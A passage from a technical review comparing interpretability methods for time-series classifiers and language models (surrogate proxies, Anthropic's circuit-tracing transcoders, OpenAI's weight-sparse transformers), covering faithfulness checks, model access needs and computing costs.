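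A test with three gastroenterologists measured how plausible the explanations are, which doesn't establish that they are faithful. The doctors' expectations matched the direction of the coefficients with agreement scores between 0.46 and 0.70, depending on the LLM, while their agreement with one another was 0.64. The explanations from some models are therefore about as plausible as a colleague's opinion.

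### A proxy fitted to simulated patients

A proxy for a model's answers works best when the question is narrow and the researcher controls the inputs. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether LLMs adjust estimates of kidney function for race, as a standard 2009 formula did. Medical societies have since abandoned that adjustment as unscientific.

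Researchers described 20,000 simulated patients to each of three LLMs, giving age, sex, race and blood creatinine level, and asked for an estimate of kidney function. They then fitted a proxy with the same form as the 2009 clinical formula, which multiplies the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The fitted multiplier was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With GPT-4's multiplier, an estimate of 55 for a White patient would become 63 for an otherwise identical Black patient, which is above the usual threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease.

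Han and colleagues drew each characteristic independently, so race couldn't stand in for creatinine or age. This avoids the error Rudin suspected in the COMPAS proxy, which may have used race in place of age and criminal history. The constant therefore describes how the LLM's answers respond to the patient's stated race.

The proxy can show only the effects its formula allows for. If an LLM adjusted for race only in older patients, a single constant would average the effect over all ages. As Han and colleagues point out, if a proxy shows no bias, the model may still be biased. They also consider it an advantage that the proxy's estimates are smooth, while the LLMs' answers cluster around certain values. Smoothness may help a doctor who uses the proxy to make predictions, but as an explanation of the LLM, the proxy omits this clustering. The three LLMs are also several generations old, so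 the constants may not hold for current models.

### Replacing parts of the network

Other researchers, who work on mechanistic interpretability, try to find the steps a network takes to compute its answer. They need white-box access, and many of them work at the companies that build the models.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. In a typical layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

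At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of up to 30 million features, only about a hundred of which are active at any token. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or being inside an acronym. Each feature reads the token's numbers at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one:

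MLP output at layer L ≈ sum, over the active features in layers 1 to L, of strength · what the feature writes to layer L

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, plus a penalty for active features. This resembles TimeSAE, but TimeSAE rebuilds the input for f to process, while the transcoder replaces part of the processing.

The replacement model is the original with all its MLPs swapped for the transcoder and its attention left in place. In an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. On the other half of these prompts, an explanation of the replacement's output would describe a prediction that the original didn't make.

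One cause is the out-of-distribution problem, which also occurs inside the network. The transcoder was trained on numbers from inside the original model. In the replacement model, it receives numbers already altered by its earlier errors, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

### Error terms

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that can't drift away from the original. They run the original on the prompt and fix the attention patterns at the values they had there, along with the scaling factors that the network uses to normalise its numbers. At every token and layer, they then add whatever the features got wrong:

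error term = true MLP output − output of the features

If the true output is (2.0, −1.0) and the features produce (1.6, −0.7), the error term is (0.4, −0.3). With the error term added, the next layer gets exactly the same input as in the original model, so the final prediction is also the same.

This perfect agreement doesn't show that the features are good. If they produced (0, 0), the error term would be (2.0, −1.0) and the match would still be exact. The features should be judged by how much of the prediction passes through the error terms.

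An attribution graph can show how much of a feature's input is unexplained. With attention and scaling fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and error terms. Suppose a feature's input is 10, of which 6 comes from other features, 1 from the words and 3 from error terms. The error terms then leave 30 per cent of the input unexplained. If the features that supplied the 6 also got 30 per cent of their own input from error terms, the unexplained share rises to 48 per cent. This share differs from prompt to prompt. The graph shows what each error term affects, but no arrows lead into the error terms, so a reader can't trace their causes.

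In one example, the prompt contains a made-up name, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym. The graph shows three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model directs its attention. The method doesn't explain this effect, because it traces what information moves between words but not why the model moves it.

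A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. With their usual settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent, in addition to what the error terms leave out. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) fairly describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

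### Intervening on the original

Ameisen and colleagues accept that a local replacement can match the original model exactly and still use different mechanisms. To test for this, they change the original's activations in the direction of one feature and measure how the other features and the output respond. In the acronym example, weakening the features for "Digital" should weaken the later features that favour a D, and if it doesn't, the path in the graph is wrong.

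Across prompts, they found that interventions on the original model gave results "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. Because these results come from the original model, they are good evidence that many of the paths are real, but weaker evidence about the size of each effect. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers run the same kind of intervention, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

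The intervention has two limits. The local replacement keeps its error terms and attention patterns fixed at their values for the original prompt, while the original model recalculates everything after each change. The graph's predictions should therefore get worse as the changes get larger, just as the straight line matched the heart-rate score near one patient but failed further away. A large change may also put the original model into an internal state that no text would produce, and its response could then be as arbitrary as a heart classifier's response to a zero-filled trace.

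### Sparse transformers and bridges

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that feature-based circuits "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms". A transcoder's features may have clear names, but the MLP it replaces is as hard to read as before.

They instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense ones.

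One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another detects their type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

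Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete sparse model, then found that dense models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger evidence than matching it on familiar ones, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models also matched it on familiar ones. Other researchers have since written short descriptions of when a single weight matters, and found that these hold up on new text more often in sparse transformers than in dense ones.

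A sparse transformer trained in this way is a readable model used from the start, as Rudin recommends, rather than a proxy. However, Gao and colleagues consider such models extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the most capable LLMs.

To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge sits before each attention step and each MLP. Its encoder translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and its decoder translates them back. Training penalises three things besides the sparse model's own mistakes in predicting text:

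1. The encoder's errors in predicting the sparse model's numbers from the dense model's.
2. The decoder's errors in the opposite direction.
3. Differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, in which one model does the first part of the computation, a bridge translates, and the other model finishes.

The hybrid runs are a much stricter test than matching answers, because if the sparse model reached the right prediction by an unrelated route, its intermediate activations would be of no use to the dense model. But the bridges check the two models only where they connect, so the dense model could still do something different between bridges. Gao and colleagues call their results with bridges preliminary.

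### Right values for the wrong reasons

Transcoders and bridges both have to reproduce the original model's intermediate results as well as its answers. TimeX sets a weaker requirement, since its proxy has to match the similarities between traces at a single point in the network.

Even so, the problem of the two identical electrodes can recur inside an LLM. Suppose two internal signals are always equal in ordinary text, and an MLP reads only the first. A transcoder feature that reads the second will reproduce the MLP's output perfectly. The error term measures fidelity, so it will be zero even though the attribution graph shows the wrong path. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention that separates the two signals. Changing only the first signal in the original model would change the output, whereas the graph predicts no change.

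Error terms are still an improvement on most explainers for time series, which don't show the user what the proxy missed on a particular input. They are also recalculated for every prompt, so they will be large on unfamiliar text that the features represent poorly.

Zhao and Ma's forecasting proxy could easily have something similar. The table applies the idea to the earlier example, where the average forecast was 100, the proxy predicted 110 and AutoGluon predicted 130.

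| | Promotion | Weekday | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's own explanation | +15 | −5 | Not shown | +10 |
| Zhao and Ma's correction (values tripled) | +45 | −15 | Not shown | +30 |
| With an error term | +15 | −5 | +20 | +30 |

A shop manager can see from the last row that the proxy can't account for two thirds of the difference between this forecast and the average, but not whether the missing 20 came from a holiday, a price change or the promotion after all.

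An error term would also have missed the code in the ten-value example, because the proxy there almost always gave the original's answer.

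## What does each choice cost in access, training and computing?

Time-series explainers, like those for language models, differ in the access they need to the original model, f. Whether a method uses a proxy or keeps f does not determine whether it needs f's weights or only its outputs.

### Access and training by method

A model's owner can share only the model's outputs, or the outputs and their gradients with respect to the input. Full access also includes the weights and internal embeddings.

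| Method | Needed from f | Data needed | What it trains | One more explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | None | Nothing | Many passes through f |
| Dynamask | Gradients | None | A new mask for each series | Many passes through f |
| TimeX | Weights, embeddings, probabilities | Series | Mask generator, copied encoder, predictor | One pass through the mask generator |
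| TimeX++ | Gradients, probabilities | Series | Mask generator, series generator | One pass through the mask generator |
| TimeSAE | Gradients, outputs | Series | Encoder, decoder | One pass through the encoder and decoder |
| ShapeX | Outputs | Series with true labels | Shape-matching network | Many queries to f |
| MASCOTS | Outputs | Series | Small proxy | Up to 20 rounds of changes, each checked on f |

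The access a method needs depends on how its explainer learns, rather than on whether it uses a proxy. MASCOTS trains a proxy and needs only the original model's outputs, while TimeX++ has no proxy and needs gradients. Training effort doesn't separate the two approaches neatly either, since TimeX trains three networks, including a proxy, and TimeX++ trains two.

Training data can also be an obstacle, because a hospital that buys a classifier may not receive the recordings it was trained on. TimeX, TimeX++ and TimeSAE can learn from the hospital's own unlabelled recordings, but they need many. Oublal and colleagues list this need as a limitation of TimeSAE and suggest using similar datasets when data is scarce.

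### Is TimeX++ a black-box method?

Liu and colleagues, the developers of TimeX++, object that TimeX treats f as a white box, and say that their own method treats it as a black box. TimeX++ does leave f untouched, and it doesn't need to know where the encoder ends and the predictor begins. But their pseudo-code trains both networks by following the gradient of the total loss, which includes f's output for the generated series. With x̃ for that series and θ for the series generator's parameters, the chain rule gives

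∂L(label)/∂θ = ∂L(label)/∂f(x̃) · ∂f(x̃)/∂x̃ · ∂x̃/∂θ

The middle factor is the gradient of f. Software normally computes it by working backwards through the network, which requires the weights. A service that returns only probabilities doesn't provide the gradient.

Training evidently used f's gradient or an estimate of it, because the full version did far better on FreqShapes than the ablation without the label loss. If training had treated f's output as a constant, the label loss would have had no effect on either network, and the full version would have done no better than the ablation.

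Someone with only query access could estimate the gradient by changing one reading at a time and recording how the output changes. A series from the Epilepsy dataset has 178 readings, so each estimate takes 179 queries, one for the original series and one for each changed reading. Training for 50 passes over 8,280 series would take about 74 million queries. Randomly changing all the readings at once would take fewer queries but give noisier estimates. Liu and colleagues don't mention using either approach.

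The TimeX++ paper's objection to TimeX is partly right. TimeX++ needs less access to the original model, because it works with any differentiable model whose owner supplies outputs and gradients. But neither method, as published, can explain a model that users can only query.

### TimeSAE and a model behind an API

Training TimeSAE with two of its four losses requires the same gradient, because those losses depend on f's outputs for rebuilt or altered series. Its algorithm for generating counterfactuals also adjusts the concepts by following a gradient through f. Oublal and colleagues nevertheless say that TimeSAE needs only to query f. When comparing running times, they describe TimeX++ as requiring white-box access, although it uses f in much the same way as TimeSAE.

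The claim matters most for TimeGPT, a large forecasting model that the study accessed through an API, an interface for querying a model on someone else's servers. The TimeSAE paper reports an AUPRC of 0.711 for TimeSAE's explanations of TimeGPT on the ETTh1 energy data, but doesn't explain how TimeSAE was trained without gradients. Training may have used gradients estimated from queries, or a local stand-in for TimeGPT. Using a stand-in would make TimeSAE a proxy method in this case.

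The same table gives TimeGPT scores of 0.592 for integrated gradients and 0.392 for TimeX. Integrated gradients needs the model's gradients and TimeX needs its weights, but an ordinary forecasting API returns neither. Without an explanation of how these scores were obtained, the TimeGPT results are poor evidence that TimeSAE works with queries alone.

A simpler version of TimeSAE would need only queries to f. It trains the autoencoder, without using f, to rebuild series, then runs f on the rebuilt and altered series. On FreqShapes, this version had an AUPRC of 0.521, compared with 0.741 for the full version. The difference gives a rough idea of how much is lost without gradients.

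### Running times

Queen and colleagues timed TimeX against Dynamask and WinIT. WinIT removes stretches of a series, fills the gaps with a generative model and measures how f's output changes. The times are in seconds.

| Method | PAM, training | PAM, explaining 534 series | Epilepsy, training | Epilepsy, explaining 2,300 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | None | 102 | None | 358 |
| WinIT | 1,810 | 5,730 | 93.3 | 84.7 |
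| TimeX | 580 | 1.04 | 247 | 1.07 |

TimeX is by far the fastest once trained. Counting training, Dynamask is fastest on PAM and WinIT on Epilepsy, with TimeX second on both.

Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in explanation time between TimeX and TimeX++. Each took about 0.16 seconds to explain the PAM test set and 0.20 seconds for Epilepsy, with margins of error as large as the times. This is expected because both methods get the map from a mask generator of the same design. Liu and colleagues say that TimeX++ trains faster because it has no proxy to train, but they give no direct comparison and call the difference "not very significant". Training TimeX++ took 3 to 15 minutes per run. On different hardware, training TimeX took about 5 minutes on average and 13 minutes on ECG.

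Integrated gradients took 5.2 seconds on PAM and 15.5 on Epilepsy, or 7 to 10 milliseconds per series if the test sets were the same size as in the TimeX paper. It was 20 to 24 times as fast as Dynamask. Oublal and colleagues report the opposite order: integrated gradients took 300 to 2,500 milliseconds per explanation and Dynamask took 150 to 800. Larger original models may explain some of the difference.

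The reported figures for TimeSAE are also inconsistent. One explanation takes 4 to 5 milliseconds in the table but 0.8 to 4 milliseconds in the text. Training takes 69 to 72 milliseconds in the table but 10 to 60 minutes in the text, so the table may give the time for a single training step. However, the papers consistently report that a trained explainer needs only milliseconds per explanation.

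### Larger originals

Queen and colleagues acknowledge that TimeX uses parameters inefficiently because it trains a separate model for the explanations. The mask generator contains an encoder as large as the original model's, and the proxy contains another. If the original encoder had 200 million parameters, TimeX would have to train more than 400 million.

This hardly mattered in their experiments, where the original transformers had only one or two layers. For larger models, they suggest but didn't test parameter-efficient tuning, which usually means freezing most of the copied weights and training a small number of new ones.

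TimeX++ has no copy to update, although it still has to run f forwards and backwards during training. TimeSAE also has to run f both ways, but its own networks don't have to grow with f. On ETTh1, these networks have about 3.5 million parameters. Replacing their convolutional layers with a transformer raised the count to 8.2 million and more than doubled the computation, but barely changed the faithfulness score.

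### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose training an explainer takes time T, each later explanation takes p, and explaining one series from scratch takes q. Training saves time overall after

n = T / (q − p)

explanations. The table works this out for TimeX and Dynamask from the times that Queen and colleagues measured.

| | PAM | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| Training TimeX, T | 580 s | 247 s |
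| One TimeX explanation, p | 0.002 s | 0.0005 s |
| One Dynamask explanation, q | 0.191 s | 0.156 s |
| Break-even, n | about 3,070 | about 1,590 |

TimeX needs many more explanations to make up its training time when the alternative is integrated gradients. With the explanation times from Liu and colleagues and the same training times, it breaks even after about 61,000 explanations on PAM and 37,000 on Epilepsy. These figures combine measurements from different machines and are probably too high, because TimeX produced its explanations five to six times as fast on the newer hardware. If training also sped up sixfold, the break-even points would be about 10,000 and 6,000.

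For classifiers this small, computing requirements are a poor reason to choose one method over another, because even the longer TimeX training run took less than ten minutes. They matter more when each query to the original model is expensive, as when small language models served as proxies for GPT-4o.

T also covers only one successful training run. A team that tried ten settings on PAM before finding a good one would need about 31,000 explanations to break even with Dynamask. Oublal and colleagues argue that TimeSAE is much easier to tune than TimeX or TimeX++. This is doubtful because they changed TimeSAE's number of concepts and loss weights from dataset to dataset, while TimeX and TimeX++ used nearly the same loss weights throughout. They also list sensitivity to these settings as a limitation.

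### When the original is updated

Integrated gradients and Dynamask use f to compute every explanation, so they reflect an update to f immediately. The mask generators in TimeX and TimeX++ take only the series as input, so after an update they would return the same maps as before, with no sign that the maps were out of date. This is true of TimeX++ even though it trains against f, because it doesn't use f to produce a map.

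The explainer therefore has to be retrained for each new version of f, and the training time has to be recovered again. Suppose a clinic asks for 100 explanations a day and its supplier updates the classifier every 30 days, which makes 3,000 explanations per version. At the speeds measured on PAM, the time TimeX saves over Dynamask on those explanations would be slightly less than the time needed to train it for each version. Starting from the previous explainer's weights should be quicker than training from scratch, but none of the three papers measures the saving.

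An API's owner may also change the model without telling its users. A user can store f's outputs for 300 series and run the same series again every week. If an update changes the output for 1 per cent of series, the chance that at least one of the 300 reveals it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This test would miss an update that switched f from one of two identical electrodes to the other.

An explainer may also need retraining for new data. When Oublal and colleagues trained explainers on ETTh1 and tested them on ETTh2, which comes from a different place, AUPRC fell by 0.09 for TimeX and TimeX++ and by 0.10 for TimeSAE. It fell by only 0.03 for integrated gradients, which requires no explainer training, but that method was the least accurate on both datasets.

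### The cost of checking

Measuring a proxy's fidelity takes little computing. If fidelity is about 97 per cent, roughly 1,100 series are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point, and each series needs only one pass through f and one through the proxy.

Checking faithfulness costs more, because someone has to change parts of each series and run f again. If each check takes time v and a team checks a share s of its explanations, the break-even point becomes

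n = T / (q − p − s · v)

If a check takes as long as a Dynamask explanation, checking one explanation in ten would raise the break-even point on PAM from about 3,070 explanations to 3,410. Checking all of them would make q − p − s · v negative, so training the proxy would never save time. The saving therefore depends on trusting most of the explanations without checking them.

TimeX also needs a test for codes hidden in its masks. The test suggested earlier trains a second proxy on masks made for other traces. If that took as long as the original training, the break-even point without any other checks would double to about 6,140. TimeX++ doesn't need a second proxy, but it still needs a check that its series generator isn't restoring the readings the mask removed, which takes only a few extra passes through the generator and f for each series.
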